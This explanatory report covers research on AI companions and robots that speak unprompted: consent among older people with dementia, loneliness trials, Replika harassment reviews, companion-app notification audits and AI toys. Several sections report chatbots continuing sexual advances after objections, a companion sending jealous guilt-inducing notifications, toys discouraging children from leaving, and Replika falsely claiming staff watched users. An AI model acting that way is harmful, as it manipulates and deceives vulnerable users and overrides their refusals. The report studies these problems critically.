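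The same knowledge can make an assistant unwelcome at home. Mennicken and colleagues (2016) compared two versions of a talking smart home, and people preferred the less proactive one, mainly because of privacy concerns. Some found the more proactive one patronising or compared it to a stranger living in their house.

Outside programming, studies disagree about when people are open to interruption in everyday life. Wei and colleagues (2021) found people at home easier to interrupt during entertainment and during work or study, but Cha and colleagues (2020) found students in dormitories more open to interruption during chores and relaxation than during work or study. Semmens and colleagues (2019) found that drivers agreed to an interruption 81% of the time when they were on the correct route and 67% when they had left it. A later analysis of the same drives found that drivers often refused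 even when the traffic was safe enough to talk, so software that checked only for safe traffic would interrupt many drivers who did not want to talk.

When an assistant asks for attention, the method people like best does not always get the most responses. Wei and colleagues had a smart speaker either play a short sound or ask "Hey, are you available?" before asking its questions. The sound produced more responses, but people preferred the spoken question, so a designer who tested only response rates would choose the method people liked less.

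Across these studies, unprompted help worked best when it concerned something the person was already doing, arrived after a completed step and left the decision to them. It did worse when it interrupted concentrated work, repeated what they already knew, entered a private conversation or changed something without asking. An urgent danger can justify an interruption that a tip about tidier code cannot. When an assistant should speak depends on both the benefits and the drawbacks of the message, which vary from person to person.

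This variation limits what any default setting can achieve. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer wanted a review to start automatically after every commit, while another found even dismissing the offer annoying. Several of Chen and colleagues' students asked to be able to switch the suggestions off or change how often they appeared. The experiment offered neither option, because the researchers would have had nothing to measure if a student switched the assistant off.

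## Can older people and people with dementia consent to a machine that speaks first?

Most participants in studies of proactive software have been students or professionals who volunteered to try it for a few hours or days. But public agencies and charities place machines that speak first in the homes of people in their eighties who live alone, some of whom have failing memories. Whether these people have consented to the contact depends on what counts as consent.

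Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise intrude on them. It protects autonomy, which is people's ability to run their own lives, including by making choices others think unwise. Doctors and researchers generally treat consent as valid only if the person has the relevant information, has the capacity to use it, decides without undue pressure and can withdraw later. Capacity means being able to understand the information, remember it long enough to weigh it, and communicate a choice.

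Old age does not remove the capacity to consent, and most older people can decide about a robot as well as anyone else. People with dementia may still be able to decide too, because capacity depends on the decision and the moment. Someone who can no longer manage their savings may still know whether they want a robot talking to them in the bedroom, and may be able to explain this in the morning but not at night.

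### What ElliQ says, and when

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp beside a tablet, and has a camera and a microphone. It prompts its users to talk or do an activity several times a day, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024).

*To stay in her home at 85, she let in AI robot ElliQ* (Saslow, 2026) describes the robot's first days with Jan Worrell, a widow on the coast of Washington State who sometimes saw nobody for several days. When ElliQ offered a game, Worrell said "Not now," and she also declined a joke. Later it asked whether she wanted to talk, and after some hesitation she agreed. Other openings draw on the user's routine. When a Florida woman came home from a walk, ElliQ asked if she had met anyone interesting, according to Fortune (2022). A user in AARP's *How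 Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* says it asks her each morning how she slept and each evening how her day was.

Saslow reports that, according to company co-founder Dor Skuler, the software uses what it observes and what it has stored about the person's habits and earlier conversations to estimate how likely the person is to respond. It expresses this as an "availability score" from 0 to 100. If the score is high, ElliQ speaks. If it is slightly lower, ElliQ may shift on the table, pulse its light or show something on its screen, much as Horvitz's LookOut could mark its icon instead of interrupting. The software then ranks a few dozen health goals, such as drinking enough water or keeping in touch with people, picks one, and adds a personal detail, such as a question about a stomach ache from earlier in the week.

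Intuition Robotics set the frequency of these prompts partly by testing the robot with about 200 people aged 62 to 97 in 2018 and 2019. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that outsiders know little more about how the robot adapts to each user because its software is proprietary.

ElliQ's availability score estimates only the chance that a person will respond, so a high score does not show that a message is welcome. Someone who has not spoken to anybody for days may respond to almost anything, and someone brought up to answer when spoken to may respond out of politeness. Fu and colleagues' PRISM, by contrast, estimated separately whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it.

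### What an agreement at setup covers

If ElliQ starts four conversations a day, a person who agrees to this at setup is agreeing to about 1,460 conversations in the first year, before anyone has written them. Someone who hires a carer also agrees to a general kind of contact without approving each sentence in advance, but a carer's manner stays roughly the same. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks, so an agreement made in January may not describe how the robot speaks in December.

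The user also has to know what happens to their answers. ElliQ's privacy policy and terms of service include consent to collect usage data and share it with partners, in this case including Broadbent and colleagues. A person could easily accept a robot for company without realising this. Written terms are especially unsuitable for some users. In a South Korean study of Hyodol, a talking doll, half of the 278 participants had no formal education.

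Memory loss causes a different problem. A woman may understand on Monday that the lamp on her table is a robot and agree to keep it, then be startled on Tuesday when it says her name. Her agreement is still on record, but she has forgotten what she learned about the robot, so she can't use it to decide whether to answer or to work out how to make the voice stop.

Someone other than the user often chooses the device, which makes it harder to tell whether the user agreed freely. New York's programme relies on local offices for the aging to identify suitable people, according to HomeCare (2022). Clinics, visiting nurses and Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people at home, have also supplied ElliQ. A person who depends on an organisation for lunch may hesitate to turn down its robot, even if nobody pressures them. According to Saslow, the firefighters who installed Worrell's robot had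 also helped bring her husband out of their home some years earlier.

A greeting also puts pressure on people to respond, because ignoring one feels rude. Hyodol, a doll that plays a grandchild, goes further. In Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), company head Kim Ji-hee describes writing its welcome for people returning home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks its owner to take it along next time. It also asks people to hold its hand or share a snack, though it cannot eat. Kim made the character dependent on purpose, because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them. Her reason is considerate, but the same lines could make someone feel guilty about leaving the house.

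To withdraw consent, a person must know that they can stop the contact, know how to do it, and be able to cope with the consequences. Within months of receiving ElliQ, Worrell cancelled her deposit on an assisted-living place, OPB reported in *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023). The robot and a medical alert watch had made her confident enough to stay at home. If she grew tired of the robot and stopped using it, she might also have to reconsider where to live.

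### New York's 95% figure

In August 2023 New York State's Office for the Aging announced that the robot ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%. *NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors* (2023) reported that more than 800 older residents had the robot in their homes. The state had bought 834, but Fortune (September 2023) reported that just over 300 people had received one. The loneliness figure is based on 107 people, according to Broadbent and colleagues.

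The announcement could mean that loneliness fell by 95% or that 95% of people felt less lonely. *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (Intuition Robotics, 2024) explains the figure by reporting that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (Gardner, 2026) gives it as the share of participants who reported less loneliness, which is far more plausible. On that reading, about 102 people felt less lonely, by an unknown amount.

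All 107 respondents had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so the survey left out anyone who returned it in the first month. ElliQ itself presented the survey, so people were telling the robot whether it had helped. The survey also had no comparison group. One New Yorker told Fortune that she might not have got through the months after her husband's death without ElliQ. She may be right, but grief often eases with time, and only a comparison with similar people who had no robot could separate the effect of the robot from the effect of time.

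In an overlapping survey across several programmes, 173 of the 278 users approached responded, and 80% of respondents agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. If none of the non-respondents felt less lonely, the share among all 278 would be about 50%. The true figure is probably between 50% and 80%.

The people who received ElliQ neither paid for it nor were paid to use it. Some of the organisations that supplied it did pay, and New York's agency was judging a programme it had bought. Skuler also co-wrote the 2024 article, which calls for randomised trials and reports that the prompts surprised or annoyed some users. Gardner's article announces a state-funded study at the University of Texas Medical Branch, in which people aged 65 and over will use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. The study was still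 recruiting in October 2026.

### Evidence from Japan and South Korea

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial in and around Tokyo with people aged 65 or over who lived alone and felt lonely. Half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks. It gave reminders and started a quiz or other small activity every morning and evening. The others had no robot until the trial was over.

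*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had the doll at home for about six months. Both studies used the same loneliness questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80.

| Robot | People analysed | Comparison | Result for loneliness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ, several programmes | 173 | None | 80% felt less lonely when the robot was with them | Broadbent and colleagues |
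| ElliQ, New York | 107 | None | "95% reduction" | Broadbent and colleagues |
| Hyodol | 278 | The same people before and after | Score fell by 2.7 points | Jung and colleagues |
| BOCCO emo | 68 | Random half had no robot | Score fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without | Murayama and Takase |

The Japanese trial is the strongest of these, but its effect was modest. The groups differed by 3.1 points, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 5.9, and the researchers had planned the trial around 7 points as the difference that would matter. Trained staff, on duty day and night, wrote the robot's replies to whatever people told it, so many of the average participant's 5.5 daily exchanges were in effect with another person. The trial therefore supports a service that combines automatic openings with human attention, but it cannot show how much the openings contributed.

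Hyodol's users became less depressed as well as less lonely, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. But they were also receiving home care visits, and the first survey was in winter and early spring, while the second was from July to November. Among the 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly. Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* summarises another Hyodol study, which found no statistically significant improvement.

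In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) found that longer use of a robot pet seemed to go with lower acceptance of it, especially among lonely people. They suggest the robot may have made people more aware of their loneliness.

None of this isolates the effect of a machine starting the interaction. A trial registered by Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, is designed to do so. It assigns about 60 care-home residents to one of three groups, which get a robot that approaches them, the same robot set to respond only when touched or when somebody moves nearby, or ordinary group activities. The robot, LOVOT, makes sounds but does not talk. No results are available yet, and the trial admits only residents who can communicate clearly and look after themselves. The Japanese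 trial also excluded people with cognitive impairment, so the best evidence leaves out many of the people whose consent is hardest to establish.

### Objections to contact and objections to silence

Critics object that these machines deceive people. ElliQ told Worrell that it was thrilled to meet her and had worried about arriving at the wrong house, though a program can produce such sentences without feeling anything. Worrell knew it was a machine, and when a firefighter called it "her", she corrected him to "it". She still later grew fond of it, and was heartbroken when a power cut left it slumped and dark. People can knowingly enjoy a fiction, as readers of novels do. The objection is much stronger when the person cannot keep in mind that it is a fiction. Someone with dementia who believes that a doll has waited all day may cut short a visit to a friend to get back to it.

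Another objection is surveillance. To judge when to speak, the robot has to observe the person's day and any visitors. Worrell's son told OPB that ElliQ's makers would know when she slept and got up. Hyodol sends its monitoring data to guardians and local welfare centres. Researchers have also used records of people's interactions with the doll to screen them for depression without asking any questions. Someone who agreed to a companion has not obviously agreed to such screening. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* reports that this method caught most people at risk but also flagged many who were not.

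Critics also fear that machines will replace human care, and the agencies that supply the machines have a reason to let this happen. Lodewick (2022) reports that part of the New York office's mission is to help people avoid high levels of publicly financed care. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* reports that the South Korean government subsidises care technology because of a staff shortage. One Hyodol owner, aged 78, told reporters that she preferred the doll to people because people had hurt her. The Japanese trial found no change in how often participants saw or phoned friends and relatives. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial lasted only four weeks, and its margin of error allows for a loss of seven contacts a month out of about 37.

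Defenders of proactive agents answer that a reactive system fails people who cannot start a conversation, and that leaving them in silence is also a choice others make for them. A woman who has forgotten that the device plays music will not ask it for a song. Others have lost the words or the motivation to begin, or cannot see the device. One early ElliQ user was 92, blind and in hospice care, according to Fortune (December 2023).

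Silence does need a justification too, but this argument does not show that a particular machine's voice is welcome. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots* reports that older people in several studies found proactive robots rude, patronising or a threat to their independence. Some benefits of these robots also don't depend on their speaking first. When one New Yorker fell at home, she called out to ElliQ, which phoned a neighbour and then her daughter.

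One result from the Hyodol study fits the defenders' concern. The 21 people who most often started free conversations with the doll improved by 4.7 points on a 15-point depression scale, while the 22 who did so least improved by 1.0. People who seldom start conversations may miss much of the benefit. But Hyodol already spoke to everyone unasked, and its prompts evidently did not eliminate the difference. Some people may also have talked more because they were recovering for other reasons.

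Whether a robot replaces human care depends largely on what would fill the hours without it. Neuroscientist Allison Sekuler argues in Desai's *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (2026) that AI can supplement human company but is not a perfect substitute for it. A robot that greets someone on a morning when nobody was going to visit takes no human care away, but it does replace care if an agency cancels a visit because the robot has already said hello.

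### Asking again, and reading the answer

The simplest remedy is to ask for the person's consent again at regular intervals, after a major software update, and whenever their health changes. For a user with memory loss, the robot could also repeat the basic facts often: that it is a machine, who put it there, and how to stop it talking.

In supported decision-making, a supporter explains the choice but leaves the decision to the person. The supporter might sit down with the person at their best time of day, switch the robot on so they don't have to imagine it, and offer one short choice at a time. "Do you want this to talk to you in the morning?" is easier to answer than a question about proactive engagement.

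When someone can no longer weigh the decision, a relative or legal representative may have to make it. The proxy should try to choose what the person would have wanted, or what is best for them if nobody knows. But a daughter who worries about her mother may choose more contact than her mother would want.

When someone lacks the capacity to give full consent, their agreement, called assent, still matters. They can show it in words or behaviour. Smiling, leaning towards the robot or talking to it after it has finished suggests assent, while turning away, covering the camera or leaving the room suggests refusal. Hospital News reports that LOVOT comforted residents of Canadian care homes, especially those with dementia. Staff there saw smiles and laughter, which are useful evidence of assent. But behaviour is easy to misread. Apathy is common in dementia, so someone who sits quietly through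 a greeting may not be enjoying or accepting it. A carer who knows the person can compare their mood on days with and without the robot.

An advance directive is a set of instructions that a person writes while they still have capacity. They cannot anticipate every feature of a robot that changes monthly, but they can set limits, such as no voices after dark, no pretending to be a grandchild, and no recordings for a particular relative. The decision is harder when the directive conflicts with the person's present feelings. A retired engineer might write that he never wants a talking doll, and later be delighted whenever he sees one. Some philosophers would follow the directive because it expresses the values he lived by, while others would follow his present pleasure because he is the one who now has to live with the decision. For something as minor and reversible as a greeting, his present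 feelings seem the better guide.

Refusal should carry more weight than agreement. Agreeing to months of contact and data collection requires some understanding, but a person can be frightened by a robot without understanding it. A refusal should therefore override the family's wishes, except perhaps for a warning of immediate danger. If the family thinks the person refused by mistake, they can try again later, and the person will have missed only a few conversations.

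Worrell's early refusals show why this rule needs some care. She was only declining a game, and if her first "Not now" had removed the robot for good, she would have lost a companion she came to value. When a person refuses one remark, the machine should drop it. If the person is afraid or keeps refusing, the machine should stop that kind of contact until somebody has talked to them about it.

### A morning greeting and an evening one

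Suppose Edith, who is 84 and has moderate dementia, lives alone and has daily visits from carers. Two years ago, when Edith could still discuss it, her daughter accepted a robot from a local agency, and Edith said she would try it. At eight each morning it greets her by name and asks how she slept. She smiles, answers at length and often hums afterwards. At seven in the evening it asks how her day was. On some evenings she looks around for whoever spoke, calls out "Who's there?" and goes to check the front door.

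If, over 30 days, she enjoyed 28 of the morning greetings and was frightened by 10 of the evening ones, a summary that counted the other 20 evenings as successes would show that 48 of 60 greetings, or 80%, had gone well. Worse, a system that estimates how likely she is to respond could count "Who's there?" as a response and rate seven in the evening as an excellent time to speak.

The two greetings need separate decisions, and Edith's agreement two years ago is not enough to decide either. Her fear is reason enough to stop the evening greeting the same day, without first assessing her capacity. Her carer can then look for the cause. Edith may be more confused late in the day, as many people with dementia are, the room may be dim, or she may not remember enough of her day to answer a question about it.

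The carer can also ask Edith about it in the morning, with the robot in view. If she says she would like it to talk at night too, her answer deserves some weight, but it does not outweigh the fear she shows at seven. The carer might try a silent picture on the screen one evening, with the lights on and someone sitting beside her, and give up the idea if she seems uneasy.

Edith's daughter may object, because she likes the evening greeting. She can tell from her mother's reply that all is well, and the robot then reminds Edith to take a tablet. These are good reasons for somebody to check on Edith, but they don't require a voice that frightens her. The daughter could phone at seven, if Edith still recognises her on the phone, and a doctor may be able to move the tablet to the morning.

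The robot can stay and keep greeting Edith in the morning, because she enjoys the greeting and the problem occurs at another time of day. Her carer should watch her reaction to it at least once a month, and again after any software update or decline in her health. If she turns away from the robot several mornings in a row, the morning greeting should stop too, even if her daughter wants to keep it.

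## What do unprompted messages do to children, lonely users and people in distress?

Edith's carer can see that a greeting frightens her and switch it off, but children and lonely adults often use companion chatbots in private, where nobody else sees the messages or how the user reacts.

Research on these users mostly measures how much they use a chatbot, regardless of who starts the conversation. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the people who confided most freely in AI companions had the lowest well-being. The link was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (2026), an article on an app maker's website, summarises short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. It also describes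 a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier chatbot use predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity for young people, surveyed American middle and high school students. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026), 57% used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and 12% used it for friendship or companionship. Both groups reported more loneliness, anxiety and depression than other students. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the chatbots did harm, since children who are already struggling may be more likely to try them.

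These studies all concern companion use in general. None compared people who use the same chatbot with and without unprompted messages, which would be necessary to find out what effect the messages add. This matters for choosing a remedy, because someone who opens an app every night out of loneliness may come to harm without ever receiving a notification, and switching notifications off would not help them.

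### Sexual advances in Replika reviews

The most detailed study of unwanted approaches by a chatbot, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), is about Replika, a companion app that its maker, Luka, advertised as "a companion who cares". The researchers started with 154,315 English reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and fairly long reviews, then used software to keep only negative ones, which left 35,105.

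Two people labelled 500 reviews by hand, looking for complaints of unwelcome sexual behaviour that left a user feeling offended, humiliated or intimidated. They agreed almost perfectly. Labels from the language model GPT-3.5 matched theirs closely enough that the researchers used it to search the full set. The two people read all 1,040 reviews it flagged and rejected 240 as false positives, leaving 800. The team then sorted the complaints by what had happened.

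| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role play | 23 | 2.9% |
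| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviews appear in more than one row. In a typical complaint about subscriptions, the chatbot sent a blurred picture that the user recognised as a nude or underwear photo, and the app offered to reveal it for a fee. One reviewer received such an offer at the seventh message, with the explanation that the chatbot had missed them.

In 21 of the reviews, the writers said they were minors, and one of them said they were in elementary school. Another 111 reviews raised worries about children or privacy, but the researchers counted these together, so the number about children alone is unknown. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and two other campaign groups say in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, that Replika remains popular with teenagers despite its age check.

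The 800 reviews make up about 0.5% of the original collection and 2.3% of the negative reviews searched. Neither figure measures how common harassment is, because most users never write a review and a person who experiences the same behaviour every day may write only one. The search could also have missed complaints, because people checked the reviews GPT-3.5 flagged but, apart from the test sample, did not check the roughly 34,000 it did not flag. The length limit removed some of the reviews likely to contain the most detail.

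A review also cannot establish what the software did. Several reviewers believed that Replika's staff were watching them through the camera because the chatbot had told them so. Namvarpour and colleagues think the chatbot had probably made this up. The reviews are good evidence that people felt watched or harassed, but weaker evidence of exactly what happened. Reviewers also seldom mention whether they or the chatbot started the conversation, and the researchers did not classify the reviews by who did. Most of the complaints that give any detail seem to describe the chatbot steering a conversation that was already under way.

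The dates suggest that the company's decisions mattered. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the company added erotic selfies of male characters. (The paper says December 2023, but its data end before then.) Early in 2023, after critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority, the developers restricted erotic role play, and complaints fell sharply. The publicity may have affected what people wrote about, but it can't easily explain a surge that began months earlier.

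### Why choosing the app is not agreeing to an advance

Namvarpour and colleagues analyse these complaints using affirmative consent, a standard from feminist writing on sexual harassment. Like any valid consent, it must be informed, voluntary and open to withdrawal, but it must also be specific and easy to give or refuse. Someone who installs a companion app has agreed to conversation, but not to every kind of conversation the app can produce.

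One reviewer picked the "brother" setting specifically so that Replika wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. Another paid for the "romantic partner" setting and objected when the character acted out an assault, which users don't agree to by choosing romance. The 177 people whose objections had no effect could withdraw only by closing the app. Many users were also poorly informed. The app stores listed Replika under health and fitness, while some of its 2024 advertisements promoted flirting and provocative selfies, so what people expected could depend on where they first heard of it.

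A chatbot can leave the first romantic move to the user with little loss, because a user who wants romance can ask for it at any time. An advance towards someone who came to talk about their anxiety can do much more harm, even though that person can say no. In terms of Horvitz's threshold for speaking, the gain *B* from an advance is small and the loss *C* is large, so the software should be nearly certain that the user wants one before it tries, though it could also ask.

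The researchers acknowledge that software has no intention to harass anyone. That lack of intent affects who is to blame, but whether the user consented depends only on what they agreed to.

### Notifications written in a character's voice

A companion app can send phone notifications to people who have closed it. These can appear to come from someone the user is fond of, unlike an ordinary app's announcement of a sale or a new feature.

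Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited the five companion apps that met their criteria and had the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, one researcher followed a script on a freshly reset Android phone, first without paying and then with a subscription. The team stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded any notifications, to see how the app would try to bring a user back.

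Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. They were difficult to turn off because at least four settings were spread over two screens. Linky also lets its users message each other, and the researchers often could not tell whether a person or a program had sent a message. They had registered as a man who wanted to chat with women, and another profile might have received different notifications.

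The other apps sent fewer messages but used related methods. All five encouraged regular visits, for example through notifications or a character who expressed worry when the user had been away. Replika keeps a "diary" of what its character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem designed to give the user something to ask about. Linky and Paradot reward users with in-app currency for enabling notifications, so a 13-year-old who enables them may want only the currency and not the messages.

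The audit used new accounts and was done only in November 2025, so it cannot show how contact changes over months. It also did not measure how the notifications affected people. The best available evidence on those effects is a small set of interviews.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and most also shared extracts from their chats. One woman had a boyfriend in another city and a companion on Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. When she visited her boyfriend, the companion sent notifications to her phone, which she disliked, asking where she was and why she was with somebody else, and adding, "I could be better." She had already started calling her boyfriend her "best friend" in the chat because the companion responded less jealously to that.

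Another participant said that her companion sometimes sent her a few unprompted messages. She suspected the company was nudging her to chat, but she also thought the companion might need someone to talk to more than she did, because it could only feel alive while talking to her. Since she believed both, a label reminding her that she was talking to a machine would probably have changed little. The interviews show that such messages can make people feel watched or needed, but not how often this happens, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and approached people who had already posted about their relationships.

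Character.AI has also contacted children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother who searched her daughter's phone for the cause of the girl's panic attacks and found several emails from the company. She opened one with the subject line "Jump back in", clicked through to the app and found dozens of conversations, including a sexual one with a character called "Mafia Husband". The emails invited a distressed child to return to that conversation, although, as far as anyone can tell, they did not cause it.

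The parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, told CBS News that Character.AI was still sending notifications to her phone two years later, according to Futurism's *Years After a Girl’s Death, the AIs That Killed Her*. If so, the software had no rule to stop sending them after two years without a reply.

Lawsuits have added little to what is known about messages like these. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI's chatbots exposed children to "unwanted sexual remarks or advances". The allegation concerns what the chatbots said unasked, not notifications, and a complaint presents only one side. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits by families, according to an editor's note at CBS News (2025). Settlements usually end a case before a court decides what caused the harm, so these are unlikely to establish whether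 the company's messages played any part.

### Toys that keep a child talking

A talking toy can reach children who can't read. It has no lock screen where a parent could glance at its messages, and siblings and visiting friends can hear it too.

In late 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys that contain chatbots. Some discussed sexually explicit topics, and some expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's finding that when testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Companion apps respond to goodbyes in a similar way, but a four-year-old is less able than an adult to recognise the tactic or leave anyway.

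Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, tested three more toys in January 2026: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. It judged 27% of the responses unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The toys may say they love the child, recall earlier conversations and ask about the child's day. Grem's makers advertise it as a source of "endless conversation".

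The results about goodbyes concern toys that prolong play the child may have started, so they don't show how often a toy starts it. A tester could measure that by leaving a toy switched on in a quiet room for a day and counting how often it speaks. The 27% figure for unsuitable responses also depends on the questions testers ask, and an adult looking for problems will ask things that most children wouldn't. The figure shows that the safeguards are weak, but a child at home may get more or fewer such answers.

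According to Common Sense Media's risk assessment (2026), some of these toys are always listening, and all of them collect data on children. Teresa Murray, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that this data can include the names of a child's favourite friends. Toy makers have responded by emphasising their work on safety and privacy. Common Sense Media advises parents not to give the toys to children aged five or under, and to be extremely cautious about giving them to children up to the age of 12.

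### Checking in after someone mentions self-harm

Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot one evening that they have thought about hurting themselves. The chatbot gives them the number of a crisis line, and the user closes the app. A reactive chatbot will do nothing more unless the user returns, while a proactive one could write the next morning to ask how they are.

There is a good case for sending a follow-up message, because people in distress may not have the energy to start another conversation or may feel they have already been a burden. The chatbot also has no other way to learn whether they called the crisis line. Missing a real need could lead to a death, so under the threshold rule a message may be worthwhile even if the user probably doesn't want one.

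Chatbots that wait for users to write also have weaknesses. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to vulnerable people. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and in exploratory comparisons it asked fewer of users who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. When people described inner distress, it increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere. A referral is often right, but if the chatbot asks nothing further, it gets less information about the people most likely to need help.

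The case against these messages concerns reliance, privacy and what happens after the message. A check-in from a romantic character may feel like proof that it cares, and the user may turn to it instead of a friend or doctor next time. The user may even start looking after the character. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it, and he began asking about its worries. A plain message from a named service, with a phone number, would carry less of this risk.

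The message might also appear on the phone's lock screen, where a parent or violent partner could see it. If the user doesn't answer, the software cannot determine whether they are asleep, annoyed or in danger. Unless a person is available to follow up, nobody will act on a missing reply, even though the user may now believe that someone is monitoring them.

None of the studies above tested this kind of check-in. A useful trial would randomly assign people to the same chatbot with or without check-ins, and measure symptoms, crises and contact with human helpers. The number of replies would be a poor measure of success, because a person can answer every message while getting worse.

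A trial of check-ins would also have to keep track of people who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group begins with 100 people. In the group that gets check-ins, 60 finish the trial and 45 of those feel better. In the other group, 80 finish and 52 of those feel better. Check-ins appear to help among people who finished, since 75% felt better with them and 65% without. But among everyone who began, only 45 people are known to have improved with check-ins, compared with 52 without. The check-in group lost 20 more people than the other group, perhaps because they found the messages intrusive, or because they recovered and lost interest. The researchers would have to contact them to find out.

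### How loneliness could attract more messages

Lonely people may be quicker to answer a message because they receive fewer from other people. If so, software that learns to contact people who answer will contact lonely people more, even if it has no information about who is lonely.

An invented example shows how quickly an app could come to send most of its messages to lonely users. The app starts by sending every user two messages a day. Each week it multiplies a user's daily number by 0.7 + *r*, where *r* is the share of messages that the user answered. Lonely users answer 60%, so their daily number grows by 30% a week. Other users answer 20%, so theirs shrinks by 10% a week. After four weeks, a lonely user receives about 5.7 messages a day and anyone else about 1.3. If one user in five is lonely, lonely users now receive just over half of all the messages. The app's overall response rate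 would rise, which could be mistaken for evidence that it was getting better at sending messages people wanted.

Companies have a financial reason to build something like this. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), fewer than 5% of companion app users pay for a subscription, so the apps depend heavily on advertising, which earns more when people keep chatting. A full loop needs five links, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

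| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Lonely people use companion chatbots more | Supported by the 12-month study that Moen describes; the student survey fits |
| Lonely people answer unprompted messages more often | Plausible, but these studies did not measure it |
| Software sends more to people who answer | ElliQ chooses its moments by the chance of a response; Rauh and colleagues did not test whether companion apps do the same |
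| More messages lead to more use | Indirect: De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye prolong chats, but did not test notifications |
| More use leads to more loneliness | Mixed: heavier use predicted loneliness over 12 months, but single sessions relieved it |

Linky sent dozens of notifications a day to a new test account with no history of loneliness, so an app can send many messages without any such loop. The loop might also fail at its second step, because depression often makes people withdraw, and someone who has stopped answering friends may stop answering a chatbot too. Software that adjusts to responses would then write to that person less and less. It would send too many messages to the lonely users who reply and might send none to those in the deepest distress.

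## How do designers limit unprompted contact?

A fixed cap would break the loop in which an app sends more and more messages to the people who answer, because the limit does not depend on how readily they reply. With a cap of two messages a day, the lonely user in that example would have stayed at two instead of reaching 5.7.

A cap is one of several controls that designers can place between a trigger and a message. They apply in roughly this order:

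1. **Opt-in.** The software sends nothing unasked until the user turns the feature on.
2. **Permitted triggers.** The user or the designer selects the events that may lead to a message.
3. **Proposal.** A language model judges whether an event deserves a message and drafts one.
4. **Permission check.** Ordinary code blocks the draft at certain hours, above a certain number of messages, or for certain users.
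5. **Delivery.** The message arrives with a reason for it.
6. **Stop rule.** If the user doesn't reply, the software stops writing.

An unwelcome message can slip past any of these controls, and a message the person needed can get stuck at most of them.

### Opt-in and permitted triggers

An opt-in protects people who installed an app for some other purpose, such as translating menus, and never wanted it to message them. It protects them less when the app rewards users for opting in. Linky and Paradot, for example, give in-app currency to users who enable notifications.

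A company can also change the default later. When OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, they were off for Enterprise customers unless an administrator turned them on, Keverenge reported. Since 18 November they have been available unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Employees still choose whether to create a dot, but they can now do so even if their employer never made a decision about dots.

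Users can pause a dot at any time. Pausing presumably stops the dot's work as well as its messages, so it doesn't suit someone who wants the overnight research without the notifications.

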